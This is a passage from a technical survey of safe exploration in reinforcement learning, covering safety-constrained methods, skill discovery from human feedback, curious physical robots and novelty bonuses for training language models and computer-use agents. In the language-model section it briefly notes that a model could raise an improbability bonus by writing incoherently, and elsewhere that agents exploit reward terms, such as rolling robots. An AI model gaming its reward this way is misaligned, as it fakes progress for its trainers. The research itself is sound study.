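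Keeping to the limit from the first episode requires some prior knowledge of what is safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduced SOOPER, a method in which this knowledge is a prior policy, meaning a cautious policy that already satisfies the limit. The prior policy might come from a simulator or from old data. The agent also trains several neural networks to predict what its actions will do, and measures its uncertainty by how much their predictions differ.

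Before each action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and follows the prior policy afterwards. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10 and there is no discounting, the agent can take an action with an estimate of 12 but not one with an estimate of 17.

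Disagreement between the networks earns the agent a bonus when it plans inside its learned model, as in other curiosity methods, but counts as extra cost in the safety check. The agent is therefore drawn to places it doesn't understand, but it goes there in reality only if the pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. As it gathers data, its uncertainty shrinks and more actions pass the check.

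Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER satisfies the limit in every episode and eventually performs as well as the best safe policy. They also tested it on five tasks where the prior policy came from a slightly inaccurate simulation. SOOPER's highest cost during training stayed within the limit in all five, and in each task it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit. The method also worked on a small remote-controlled race car.

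They credit ActSafe, a 2025 method, with a similar safety guarantee. Its agent first explores without a task reward, expanding the set of policies known to be safe, and only then learns the task. This is closer to what CEM attempts, but the agent may perform poorly on the task during the first phase.

SOOPER's proof assumes that the prior policy is safe, that the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable, and that the environment responds smoothly to its actions. The limit still applies to expected cost, and the agent restarts after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on particular states and learning without restarts to future work. Yang's dissertation concludes that an agent learning from scratch cannot be absolutely safe. SOOPER is consistent with this conclusion because its agent starts with a prior policy that is assumed to be safe.

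## Learning from people what to avoid

SOOPER and the other methods with a cost limit need someone to define the safety cost before training. People often find it easier to recognize bad behaviour than to define it, so several researchers have tried methods that learn what to avoid from videos, comparisons or labels instead. All their experiments were in simulation, and most used a program in place of people. Most of this work concerns unsupervised skill discovery, a kind of task-agnostic exploration in which an agent learns many distinguishable behaviours, called skills.

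### How an agent discovers skills

A skill is a policy that depends on a code z as well as on the state. The agent draws a code at random and follows the matching behaviour. Early methods such as DIAYN maximize the mutual information between states S and skills Z,

I(S; Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z),

which is the state entropy of all the skills together minus the average state entropy within one skill. If a robot has four skills and each keeps it in a different room, it scores 2 bits. But it also scores 2 bits if the four skills merely hold its arm at four slightly different angles, so these methods often produce static skills.

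Later methods reward distance. In METRA, the agent learns a function φ that turns each state into a point in the same space as z, with consecutive states at most 1 apart. The reward for a step from s to s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

Without discounting, the total reward over an episode depends only on the first and last states. Each skill is therefore rewarded for ending as many steps away as possible in its own direction, however the agent gets there. A robot that rolls across a room gets the same reward as one that walks, if φ maps their final states to the same point.

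Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) warn in *Do's and Don'ts* that such agents may learn to trip, roll or enter hazardous areas. In their tests, a simulated four-legged robot trained with METRA learned to move mainly by rolling, which could damage a real robot.

### Videos of dos and don'ts

Their remedy, DoDont, needs very few examples. The standard version uses eight videos, four of desired behaviour and four of undesired behaviour, with no record of actions or rewards. An instruction network learns to tell whether two consecutive frames come from a desired video (1) or an undesired one (0). Its output p then multiplies the METRA reward:

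r = p(s, s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

Multiplying METRA's reward by p turns a reward of 0.8 into 0.76 if p is 0.95, and into 0.04 if p is 0.05. Adding p to the reward instead worked less well at every weight the researchers tried. But p is never negative, so the agent gets little reward for entering a hazard and no penalty. Crossing one can still increase the agent's total reward if there is more reward on the other side.

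In one test, the left side of the environment was hazardous, so the desired videos showed movement to the right and the undesired videos showed movement to the left. METRA agents explored both sides, while DoDont agents avoided the hazardous side and covered the safe one well. A version of METRA with a hand-written weight, 1 on the right and 0 on the left, did even better than DoDont, so videos have little advantage when a single line of code can describe the hazard.

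They helped more in a test where the agent had to run without rolling or flipping over. For the two-legged Cheetah robot, a hand-written reward that favored running and penalized flipping worked poorly, perhaps because running sometimes triggered the penalty. DoDont agents learned to run and avoided the unwanted movements. SMERL and DGPO, two earlier methods that combine a task reward with a reward for diversity, hardly left the starting point even when they used the instruction network as their task reward.

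The undesired examples were important. In a further test with videos of running and of random movement, Kim and colleagues raised every p below 0.5 to 0.5, so that the network barely discouraged any behavior. The agent then took far longer to learn to run. With the full method, it learned to run from just one video of each kind, and it ran in directions the video did not show.

Kim and colleagues produced the running examples by training agents on the true task reward for more than two million steps and recording them. They took the undesired examples from an existing dataset. The experiments therefore still relied on hand-written rewards to make the videos. The researchers acknowledge that videos from the agent's own environment are not readily available in real applications.

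### When the network has not seen the danger

DoDont's instruction network can misjudge behaviour that its training videos leave out. In a later test, reported in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) gave both the DoDont agent and its instruction network only camera images. With DoDont, the Cheetah robot flipped over in more than 35% of episodes, compared with more than 70% under METRA. The instruction network had classified its training videos with over 97% accuracy, partly by using the colour of the ground, which varied with position. When the robot got into undesired postures that the videos had not shown, the network rated them as desired.

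Kim and colleagues had foreseen this shortcut. In their tests of running and flipping, they used plain floors in the videos and gave the agent direct measurements of its state. The later result is therefore consistent with theirs, but it shows how much the protection depends on what the network happens to learn from a few examples.

Yang and colleagues replaced the videos with written descriptions. Their method, FoG, uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare each image with phrases such as "flips over" and "stands normally". If the undesired phrase fits better, the agent gets no reward for that step. Among the methods that explored widely, FoG led to the fewest flips. But someone still has to name the danger, and the method can fail when there are several. When the researchers used FoG to discourage Cheetah from both flipping and entering one area, it stopped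 flipping but still entered the area.

### Preferences between behaviours

A person who watches the agent during training can object to dangers that nobody thought of beforehand. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, give this as a reason for learning from preferences. Their method, HaSD, shows a person two short segments of behaviour and asks which is better. A neural network learns a reward r_H that explains the answers, on the assumption that the person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 with probability

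exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r_H over the two segments. If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%. The agent then maximizes

r = α r_H + r_D,

where r_D is the reward for discovering skills and α sets the weight of the preferences. Unlike p in DoDont, r_H can be negative, so the agent can lose reward by entering a hazard.

The sign of α determines whether a model of what people want to avoid trains the agent to avoid it or to do it. Suppose r_H is −5 for a step into a hazard. With α = 0.2, the weight in most of the experiments, the step lowers the agent's reward by 1, but with α = −0.2 it raises the reward by 1. Hussonnois and colleagues warn that a negative α can produce skills "contrary to human value" and recommend always keeping it positive.

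They first tested HaSD in a round room with four hazards. The skills came from LSD, a forerunner of METRA that rewards straight-line distance. LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazards, while HaSD's covered most of the safe area and went around them. A second agent then learned to combine the finished skills to reach random goals, with no information about the hazards:

| Source of the skills | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
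|---|---|---|
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with the true reward | 75.6% | 9.5 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD had a 44% lower safety cost than LSD and reached almost as many goals. SMERL with preferences was safer but reached far fewer goals, because it optimizes for the preferences first and variety second.

The hazard-room test used five simulated robots in a square room with four hazardous areas. With two of them, a simple point robot and a racing car, LSD explored widely but entered hazards, while HaSD balanced exploration and safety better. The other three robots (a car and two with legs) hardly learned to move under LSD, so they rarely entered the hazards. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether preferences make a wide-ranging explorer safer.

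In the push-room test, the preferred behaviour was to move a box as far as possible from where it started. All five robots pushed it to more places under HaSD than under LSD. This is evidence that preferences can direct exploration towards an object. The test didn't measure safety, though, and the same preference would make damage more likely if the box were a vase.

### How much judgment it takes

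In these tests, the preferences came from a program that compared segments using a hand-written reward. In the hazard room, this reward was the distance from the start, minus 100 for being in a hazard and minus 10 for passing through a wall. The agent did not see the formula, but the researchers had still defined the dangers beforehand. The program also applied the same rule throughout, so the experiments don't test whether people would notice and correct an unforeseen danger.

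To test with real preferences, the researchers made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to simulate a person during training. The results were similar to those with the hand-written reward, but noisier. In the round room with simulated preferences, an agent that received only 40 comparisons respected the preferences about as poorly as LSD did.

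HaSD is especially likely to miss rare dangers because it picks the segments at random. If 1% of segments include a hazard, there is a 45% chance that none of the 80 segments in 40 comparisons will show it. People can also judge only what the agent has already done, whereas the mentor in Mentee can take over before a dangerous step. HaSD's agents explored without any preferences for the first 30,000 steps in the round room and 150,000 with the robots, because early behaviour is too incoherent to compare usefully.

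Comparisons become less efficient when there are many kinds of desired behaviour, so Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, ask for a label such as "running" or "jumping", or "irrelevant" for anything unwanted. In a small test, they gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes. Their labels disagreed with the simulated person's 30% of the time, partly because the program's rule didn't match their own judgment of borderline cases. This is a reason for caution about results that rest on simulated feedback alone. The single "irrelevant" label also covers both a harmless pause and a fall down the stairs.

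### Places that nobody has labelled

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, reduced the number of judgments further. In most of their tasks, a simulated teacher labelled just 40 segments of 20 steps each as good, neutral or bad. The teacher called a segment bad if any part of it was undesirable. COLLIE multiplies the METRA reward by a weight w, which depends on the distances from the current state to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples:

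w = (e^(−d_neutral) + 2e^(−d_good)) / (e^(−d_bad) + e^(−d_neutral) + e^(−d_good)).

If the nearest bad example is 0.5 away and the others are 3 away, w is about 0.21. COLLIE measures these distances with φ, which keeps states close together if the agent can get from one to the other in a few steps. This assumes that neighbouring states are about equally desirable. The top of a staircase doesn't fit this assumption, since it is safe but only one step from a fall.

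The researchers compared COLLIE with METRA and with a version of DoDont that learned from labels collected during training. These are the shares of visited squares that were safe, for the four-legged Ant robot:

| Task | METRA | DoDont with labels | COLLIE | Hand-designed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go north | 20.4% | 93.4% | 96.9% | 92.6% |
| Stay within a range | 23.9% | 36.7% | 80.9% | 94.3% |
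| Avoid holes | 74.7% | 83.2% | 90.6% | 98.9% |

With only ten labels, COLLIE's results varied much more between runs. In the northward task, its average score for safe squares minus unsafe ones fell from 1,333 to 801, still well above METRA's −1,426. Even good information about hazards did not always keep the agent out of them. In another environment, only 37% of the squares visited were safe with the hand-designed weight, compared with 28% under METRA. This may be because, as in DoDont, a low weight removes the reward for entering a hazard but adds no penalty.

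If nobody has judged a hazard and its state is equally far from the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, w is exactly 1, and the agent explores there as freely as under METRA. To reduce gaps in the labels, COLLIE has people label the segments least like those already labelled. But these segments come from the agent's own experience, so the agent has to enter a new hazard before anyone can label it.

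### Failures as training data

Quessy and colleagues used skill discovery to collect the examples from which a second agent learns what is safe. Before it acts, this agent learns from the stored examples to estimate which states break a constraint. It also learns a safe set, the states from which it expects to reach its goal. It needs examples of both success and failure, which people usually supply by demonstrating the task or programming a controller.

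In a simple simulated task, a point had to get around a block to reach a goal. An agent with four skills explored for four million steps. The researchers then collected 100 runs that reached the goal and 100 that hit the block, and used them to train the second agent. For comparison, they trained other agents on the same number of runs from hand-programmed controllers, or on controller failures combined with learned successes.

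The agent trained on controller data did best at first, but its examples were less varied and it had trouble expanding its exploration safely. After 50 more episodes, the agent trained on data from skill discovery had a larger safe set. Quessy and colleagues conclude that diverse data make exploration safer because the agent knows more ways to fail. Their evidence consists of task returns and maps of what the agents had learned, not collision counts. It therefore supports the claim that diversity reduces accidents less strongly than the claim that it lets an agent explore further.

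In a version of the task with camera images and controller data, agents with fewer than 125 demonstrations were overcautious and failed to reach the goal. Each failure shrank the safe set, until the agent stayed where it started. Quessy and colleagues solved this with "optimistic forgetting", which discards the last 25 episodes if they went badly. Agents could then learn from as few as 25 demonstrations, although the discarded episodes might contain the only record of a new hazard.

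The method used minimal supervision. The simulator reported every collision, and during skill discovery the researchers had to add a penalty for hitting the block and a bonus for reaching the goal, because otherwise the agent got stuck on the block. The method also needs about as many failures as successes, which would be expensive outside a simulator. If a hazard appears in none of the stored runs, the agent has no examples from which to predict it. The safe set still offers some protection, because the agent tends to stay near states from which it has already succeeded. COLLIE, in contrast, lets the agent freely explore places that nobody has judged.

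## Physical robots

A simulated robot can flip over in most of its episodes without doing any damage. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer* that a real fall can break the robot, damage property or injure a bystander, and that no reset can undo it. They think training on real robots is limited more by the number of falls it takes than by the reward the robot finally reaches.

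Some recent work on curious robots was done only in simulation, so it provides little evidence about damage. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), for example, reports training a simulated arm and hand for 10 million steps. Experiments on hardware use far fewer steps. In the study of a real robot hand described below, each agent had 25,000.

Exploration can still be worth some risk. *SOMBRL* (2025) describes a remote-controlled car that had to learn a parking manoeuvre with a drift from a sparse reward. The car learned the manoeuvre when it received a bonus for situations in which its model was uncertain. Without the bonus, it succeeded in only one of five attempts and otherwise learned to stay at the start. Staying there avoids collisions, but the hardware results include only the task reward, so nobody can tell from them how many collisions the extra exploration caused.

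### A hand that learns to press gently

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand whose 20 motors pull on tendons. The tendons make it prone to wear. Huang and colleagues defined the impact at a fingertip as the increase in sensed force from one time step to the next:

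mₜ = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ).

If a hand goes from no contact to a push of 20 newtons in a single step, the impact is 20 newtons. If it builds up to the same push evenly over 40 steps, or two seconds, the impact at each step is 0.5 newtons.

No robot can handle an object without some impact, so the penalty is lenient towards small ones:

penalty = −Σᵢ (1 − a(mᵢ)) mᵢ, where a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2))).

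The sum runs over the fingertips, and a(m) is the acceptability of an impact, between 0 and 1. The penalty is about 0.12 for an impact of 1 newton, 1 for 2 newtons, and almost 5 for 5 newtons. Huang and colleagues chose the curve themselves because they did not have enough data to estimate the probability of damage, which the curve would ideally reflect. They also considered limiting the motors' force, but that would rule out tasks such as hammering, which need a moment of high force.

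### Results from the simulated hand

In the first experiment, the simulated hand had a block to explore but no task. One agent earned a curiosity bonus whenever it reached a state that its predictive model had judged improbable. Its largest impact per trial was mostly between 5 and 15 newtons. Adding the penalty lowered that range to 0–5 newtons. These figures exclude trials with no impact, so they don't show how often impacts occurred. Huang and colleagues concluded that curiosity alone was impractical on a real robot if the robot or nearby objects were susceptible to wear.

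They then set a task in which the hand earned a reward of 1 for pressing the block with more than 5 newtons. An agent with only this reward learned quickly but struck the block hard. An agent that also had the penalty encountered it before finding the reward, and learned to avoid all contact. Adding the curiosity bonus did not solve this, because the hand can move in so many ways that the agent could find surprises by exploring unusual finger positions without touching much.

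Huang and colleagues therefore made the agent curious about the penalty itself. Five neural networks learn to predict the penalty that an action will bring. Whenever the penalty is not zero, curiosity and penalty together give the agent

b · surprise + (1 − b) · penalty,

where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the networks gave to the actual penalty. The weight b is close to 1 for a small penalty and close to 0 for a large one. Suppose the surprise is 1. A light touch with a penalty of −0.1 and b = 0.9 earns the agent 0.89, while a blow with a penalty of −5 and b = 0.01 costs it 4.94. Without the weight b, the agent could profit from a hard blow that was surprising enough.

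Agents with this reward learned to press the block as quickly as agents without any penalty, and with much smaller impacts. The researchers also tried a fragile block, which "broke" if an impact exceeded 3 newtons. Breaking it ended the episode with a reward of −0.5, and success earned 5. Agents with the task reward alone broke the block a few times and then kept away from it. Curiosity about the penalty was the only approach that worked well on both tasks. Agents trained with ICM, the bonus for errors in predicting compressed images, learned neither task. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds per task.

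### Results from the real hand

On the real hand, pressure sensors in the fingertips measured the force, and the block was a piece of foam attached to a force sensor. Each method had three runs. The agent that was curious about the penalty again learned to press the block faster and with smaller impacts than an agent with only the task reward, and it learned the fragile task more consistently than the others. The agent with the general curiosity bonus kept exploring the hand's movements and struggled even with simple pressing.

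For comparison, Huang and colleagues also ran an ICM agent and a randomly moving agent on the real hand. Both sometimes hit the block by chance, but neither solved the tasks consistently, and their impacts often exceeded 5 newtons. This is direct evidence that a curious agent can strike hard on real hardware. But the random agent did so too, and the researchers give no rates that would distinguish the two, so it remains unclear whether curiosity makes a robot rougher than random movement does.

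The researchers measured force, not damage. The foam block could not shatter, so "breaking" was only a rule for ending the episode, and the study gives no figures for repairs or tendon wear. The impact measurements that compare methods on the real hand cover only successful trials, so they leave out the failed attempts, many of which happen early in training, before an agent has learned to control its fingers.

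### Legged robots

*Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the fullest account of what exploration does to a robot's body. The researchers trained D'Kitty, a small four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints, to discover skills without any task reward. The robot moved differently for each skill code and received more reward when its movements were predictable from the code. Training took 20 hours over three days, including maintenance, and produced about 300,000 steps of data.

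An episode ended early if the robot tilted by more than about 25 degrees. In the first hour, the robot learned to stay upright, and the researchers say it did so because staying upright made episodes longer. It received no penalty for falling, so the survival effect seen in simulated agents also appeared on a real machine.

The researchers still had to tighten screws and sometimes replace motors during training, though they found that they could avoid replacements by running the motors at about half power. A scripted routine for getting the robot back on its feet was slow and did not always work, and it was faster for a person to set the robot upright. Two robots at first shared a walled area of four by four metres. Collisions became more likely as the robots learned to travel, so the researchers removed one of them about two-fifths of the way through.

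The robot fell once in 20 tests of the finished skills. There is no count of falls, replaced motors or human resets during training, so the damage and human work involved in those 20 hours are unknown. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) addresses how to measure such effects for robots that practise without resets.

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, added a safety constraint to skill discovery on a larger quadruped, the Unitree A1. Their method, URSA, uses a neural network to compress the robot's joint angles and torso height into two numbers that describe its posture. A skill is the average of these numbers over time. URSA keeps a repertoire of 4,096 descriptions. When the robot reaches a new posture in a safe state, URSA adds its description and discards whichever entry lies closest to another one. The repertoire therefore spreads out over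 the postures that the robot can safely reach. A policy learns to carry out each skill while also earning a reward for walking forwards, so the robot explores while pursuing a task.

The researchers defined the safe states by hand. Each posture has an uprightness score u, and a state is safe if u is above 0.7. The cost of a step is 0.7 − u, and each skill's expected discounted total cost must not exceed zero. Safe steps have a negative cost, so they can offset unsafe ones. If u is 1 when the robot stands and 0 when it lies on its side, a robot could spend about 30% of its time lying down, in short spells, and still satisfy the constraint. The reward for staying upright discourages this. In a second experiment, on walking at chosen speeds, the researchers set the cost of safe steps to zero, so those steps could not offset unsafe ones.

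URSA learned from five hours of data on the real robot. Much of the trial and error took place inside a learned model, on imagined sequences of 15 steps. The gaits ranged from walking with the torso near the ground to more agile movement. Grillotti and colleagues compared URSA with DayDreamer, which learns one gait, and DOMiNiC, which learns eight gaits that must all be nearly optimal. In simulation, URSA covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles.

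The researchers tested whether variety is useful by disabling single joints or whole legs and giving the robot eight attempts to find a gait in its repertoire that still worked. URSA did best in five of nine damage scenarios in simulation and three of five on the real robot. In simulation, DOMiNiC coped better when whole legs failed. The real-robot results are medians of only two runs, so they are weak evidence of how reliable the advantage is.

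The researchers disabled the joints on purpose, so these tests concern recovery from damage, not the damage that exploration causes. The study does not report how many times the robot fell during the five hours. Grillotti and colleagues acknowledge that a person had to bring the robot back whenever it left the training area, and they suggest learning the safety boundary from data instead of defining it in advance. They also note that the choice of inputs affects what the robot discovers. Without inputs from the rear joints, for example, the robot would probably learn less varied movements for its rear legs.

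### Recovery controllers and sturdier hardware

Daneshmand and colleagues address falls with a separate recovery controller, which takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region specified by the designer. The main learning rule credits the robot only with its own actions, not the controller's. A second rule trains the robot to copy the controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries. Compared with a standard algorithm in simulation, the method reduced falls by a factor of 255 for the two-legged Cheetah, 43 for Ant and 21 for a model of the Unitree Go1 quadruped. On Ant, 8.7% of the controller's interventions still ended in a fall. The method needs a working recovery controller from the start, and Daneshmand and colleagues do not claim that it is practical on hardware yet.

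In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a teacher robot protects a humanoid as it learns in the real world, detects its failures and resets it. The humanoid has to be light enough for the teacher to handle, and people still have to design the sequence of lessons for each task.

Another option is to build a robot that tolerates accidents. *BaRiFlex* (2023) introduces a partly flexible gripper, which learned by trial and error to pick up a cube from a table. The gripper hit the table 49 times without being damaged and reached a 100% success rate after 175 steps. Such counts of accidents during learning on hardware are rare, but this one comes from ordinary reinforcement learning without a curiosity bonus, and the paper does not report the condition of the table.

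### Pain signals for an agent with one body

These robots all learned what their bodies could withstand by putting them at risk. In *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, Maass (2026) considers nociception, the body's detection of harmful strain, in an agent that has only one body and does not retrain its policy after deployment. Maass proves that two bodies with different resistance to wear become distinguishable only in proportion to the wear they have already undergone. The agent can therefore learn how durable its body is only by causing it some wear.

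Maass's agent divides its time among several activities, each of which produces output and wears the body. It receives a pain-like signal from an activity only while performing it, and the signal rises with the activity's load and the wear so far. In each period the agent chooses the mix of activities with the highest expected output that keeps the signal below a ceiling, and it assumes that an untried activity produces no signal.

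This assumption resembles the optimism behind many exploration bonuses, and here it works against the agent. When the cost the agent experiences reaches the ceiling, it switches to whichever activity of unknown cost has the highest reward, however harmful that activity is. Suppose a robot does one job at a time, with a cost ceiling of 0.4. Lifting yields a reward of 10 with a cost of 0.9, pushing yields 8 with a cost of 0.8, and sorting yields 5 with a cost of 0.1. The robot starts with lifting, experiences the cost and switches to pushing. If it remembers both costs, it then tries sorting and stays there. If it remembers only the cost of its latest job, it again assumes that lifting has no cost and goes back to it.

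The main test was a simulation of 2,000 floor layers' knees, which wear at rates based on published measurements:

| Strategy | Age at which work ends | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort, no signal | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Signal without memory | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Signal with memory | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Gentle work from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

Compared with full effort, the signal with memory lengthened the working life of 69.3% of the bodies and shortened none. Starting with gentle work added more years but reduced output somewhat, and it required knowing in advance which work was gentle. However, when Maass added a work rule that capped kneeling for everyone, the same mechanism shortened careers by about a year on average.

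Maass predicts that the signal is useful when an individual cannot foresee a threat and would lose little by avoiding it but a great deal by ignoring it. In a simulated fleet of machines with hidden weaknesses, agents with both signal and memory lost 15% of the machines, compared with 55% without the signal and 53% without the memory. For a simulated care robot, the signal alone extended certified service from 51.5 months to 323.3. Adding memory reduced this by 34 months, because the robot could already work out from its motors how much harm each activity did. A simulated rover gained 196 months, but 181 of them came from caution without any signal, because the rover's wear was predictable from its load.

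Maass did not test a physical robot, and the agents chose among ready-made activities instead of learning to move. The proposal complements the work of Huang and colleagues, whose robotic hand learned about painful contact from repeated touches that a fragile body might not survive. In Maass's model, though, the signal measures only strain on the agent's own body, so a robot could knock a vase off a table without triggering it.

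### Objects and people nearby

Some exploration rewards encourage a robot to disturb its surroundings. In *ALAN*, Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak (2023) let a robot arm explore two toy kitchens and rewarded it for changing them. Their system removes the robot from the camera image and measures how much of the rest differs from the first image of the trial. It also rewards the arm when networks that predict these changes disagree. In fewer than 150 trials of 20 steps each, the arm collected enough experience to pick up a knife and open a cabinet or a fridge when shown a picture of the goal.

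The reward for disagreement fades as the networks learn, but the reward for change does not. The reward for change also does not distinguish between moving an object and breaking it. Change is measured from the first image, so a pan that the arm knocks down in the second step can keep adding reward until the end of the trial. People intervened for safety or when an object such as the knife or pan had fallen, and Mendonca and colleagues describe these interventions as minimal. A toy kitchen also limits how much damage an arm can do, so the result is little evidence of what the same reward would do in a real one.

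In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) did measure a risk to nearby objects. Their robot arm had to cross a table of similar-looking containers with unknown weights and centres of mass, and it could not avoid pushing some of them. They measured safety by the angle at which a container tipped. The robot estimated this angle with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of its estimates, and allowed for pushes that did not go as planned. It started in a region known to be safe and extended that region as it learned.

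A version that ignored the randomness tipped an object too far in 50.9% of 55 simulated trials. The full method did so in 3.6% or none, depending on how much randomness it assumed, and reached the other side more than twice as often. The researchers then tested a real arm with a spatula on crisp cans weighted with rocks and foam. In two arrangements, their method kept all the cans from tipping too far, while an arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over.

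That arm was not exploring, so the hardware test does not show how many objects a curious robot would topple. The method could still suit such a robot, since Shinde and colleagues assume that a separate exploration algorithm chooses where to go. But the designer has to decide in advance that tipping is the danger and how much tilt to allow. The hardware test also needed a camera to track markers and measure each can's angle. The method does not account for one object falling against another, which could matter on a crowded shelf.

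None of these hardware experiments measured injury to people. People appear mainly as helpers who set D'Kitty upright, fetched the A1 or retrieved a fallen knife. This work brought them close to the robot just after something had gone wrong, so a count of interventions would help judge the risk to people as well as the working time required. Huang and colleagues mention feeding a patient as a task that calls for gentleness, but their 3-newton limit applied to a block of foam, and sensors in the fingertips would not detect a blow from the back of the hand.

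## Exploration bonuses in language models

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual set-up, described in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the reward often depends only on the final answer. The model explores mainly by sampling tokens at random, and some designers add a bonus for policy entropy to keep its choices varied. In 2025 and 2026, researchers also added rewards for novelty when training models to solve mathematics problems and agents to operate websites and computers.

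### What counts as new in text

Some methods treat improbable text as new. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) reward a model for responses to which it gave a low probability, and for responses on which several estimates of expected reward disagree. Their analysis suggests that the first bonus discourages confident mistakes and encourages variety among correct responses. However, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that a model can raise a bonus for improbable text by writing incoherently.

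Long texts, like camera images, rarely repeat exactly, so simple visit counts do not work. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses a coin-flipping network to estimate the exploration bonus without counting visits. Each time the model produces a piece of text, the network receives a numerical description of it and is trained to predict a fresh set of coin tosses, recorded as +1 or −1. The tosses are random, so the network's best output is the average of the tosses paired with that text so far. After n visits, the typical size of this average is 1/√n, which is the usual count bonus. *Count Counts* (2025) applies such a network to the model's internal activations to reward unusual lines of reasoning.

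Another method compares several responses to the same prompt. It averages the model's activations over each response and gives a larger bonus to a response whose average points in a direction that the others seldom cover. The method comes from *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses it with a weight of 0.1.

### Counting final answers

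Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count only final answers, not the reasoning that leads to them. They had noticed that ordinary training makes a model's answers less varied, even on questions it has not yet solved. Counting answers is practical because, although the number of possible texts is enormous, the models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many attempts. The bonus is again 1/√N, where N is now the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. They weight it by 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the model. They let the update change only the reasoning, to stop the model from collecting the bonus by attaching a rare answer to its usual reasoning.

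This bonus helped the models solve more of the training questions but did not consistently improve their test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that the models returned to wrong answers too often. Returning to a state in a game with random outcomes can reveal something new, but a wrong answer to a mathematics question stays wrong. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is 0.5 the first time an answer appears, zero the fourth time and −0.4 the hundredth time. They also tried a penalty for giving the same answer several times in one batch of attempts.

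They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on an easier and a harder set of questions and tested them on four sets of competition problems. The first figure in each cell is the share of single attempts that were correct at the end of training, and the second is the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts:

| Model and training questions | No bonus | Count bonus minus constant | Penalty for repeats |
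|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier | 21.5% / 39.5% | 22.8% / 41.7% | 23.8% / 42.6% |
| Llama, harder | 19.6% / 36.2% | 24.2% / 39.3% | 22.7% / 41.0% |
| Qwen, easier | 38.1% / 59.3% | 39.1% / 57.8% | 38.2% / 61.0% |
| Qwen, harder | 39.9% / 58.0% | 41.9% / 58.9% | 41.2% / 59.4% |

The gains are mostly small, and for Llama some are no larger than the variation between the three training runs. Part of the advantage also exists because Llama without a bonus got worse late in training. Its single-attempt score on the harder questions fell from a peak of 21.8% to 19.6%.

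### Agents that look for new observations

An agent that acts over many steps receives observations from its environment, which gives designers something more concrete to count. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, define the state as the set of all observations so far in the episode. They worried that rewarding novelty would distract the agent from its task, so they penalized repetition instead. Whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one, the agent loses one-fortieth of the reward for success. In an episode of L steps with D repeats, the agent sees L − D different observations, so for a given length, the penalty is smallest when the agent sees the most different observations.

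They tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on household tasks in the text simulation ALFWorld. After 100 rounds of training, they compared it with an otherwise identical agent without the penalty. In rooms new to both agents, the penalty cut the share of repeated observations from 61.8% to 36.6% and raised the share of episodes in which the agent found the object it needed from 64.8% to 85.9%. After longer training, the agent with the penalty completed 94.0% of the tasks, and it succeeded in 78.3% of episodes in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

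The agent also made fewer invalid moves, but this is weak evidence of safety, because Dupty and colleagues assume that an invalid move leaves the environment unchanged. A destructive move that works usually produces an observation the agent has not seen, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

A novelty bonus does not always help. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent that searched for documents received a bonus of 0.1 if no other attempt in the batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. The agent without the bonus extended its abilities further, although a hardware problem stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps.

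Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenExplorer*, trained an agent to explore a real Linux desktop and web browser with no task at all. The state is the screenshot plus a numerical summary of the text on it. A second model predicts what the screen will look like after each action, and the agent's curiosity reward is

1 − sim(actual screen, predicted screen),

where sim measures how alike two screens are. The agent also earns rewards for changing the screen and for describing its intentions in words that match what is on it. The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, often clicked in the wrong places. Training raised the average difference between the screens it reached from 0.21 to 0.51 on a scale where 0 means identical. Without the curiosity reward, the agent hardly learned to use the desktop.

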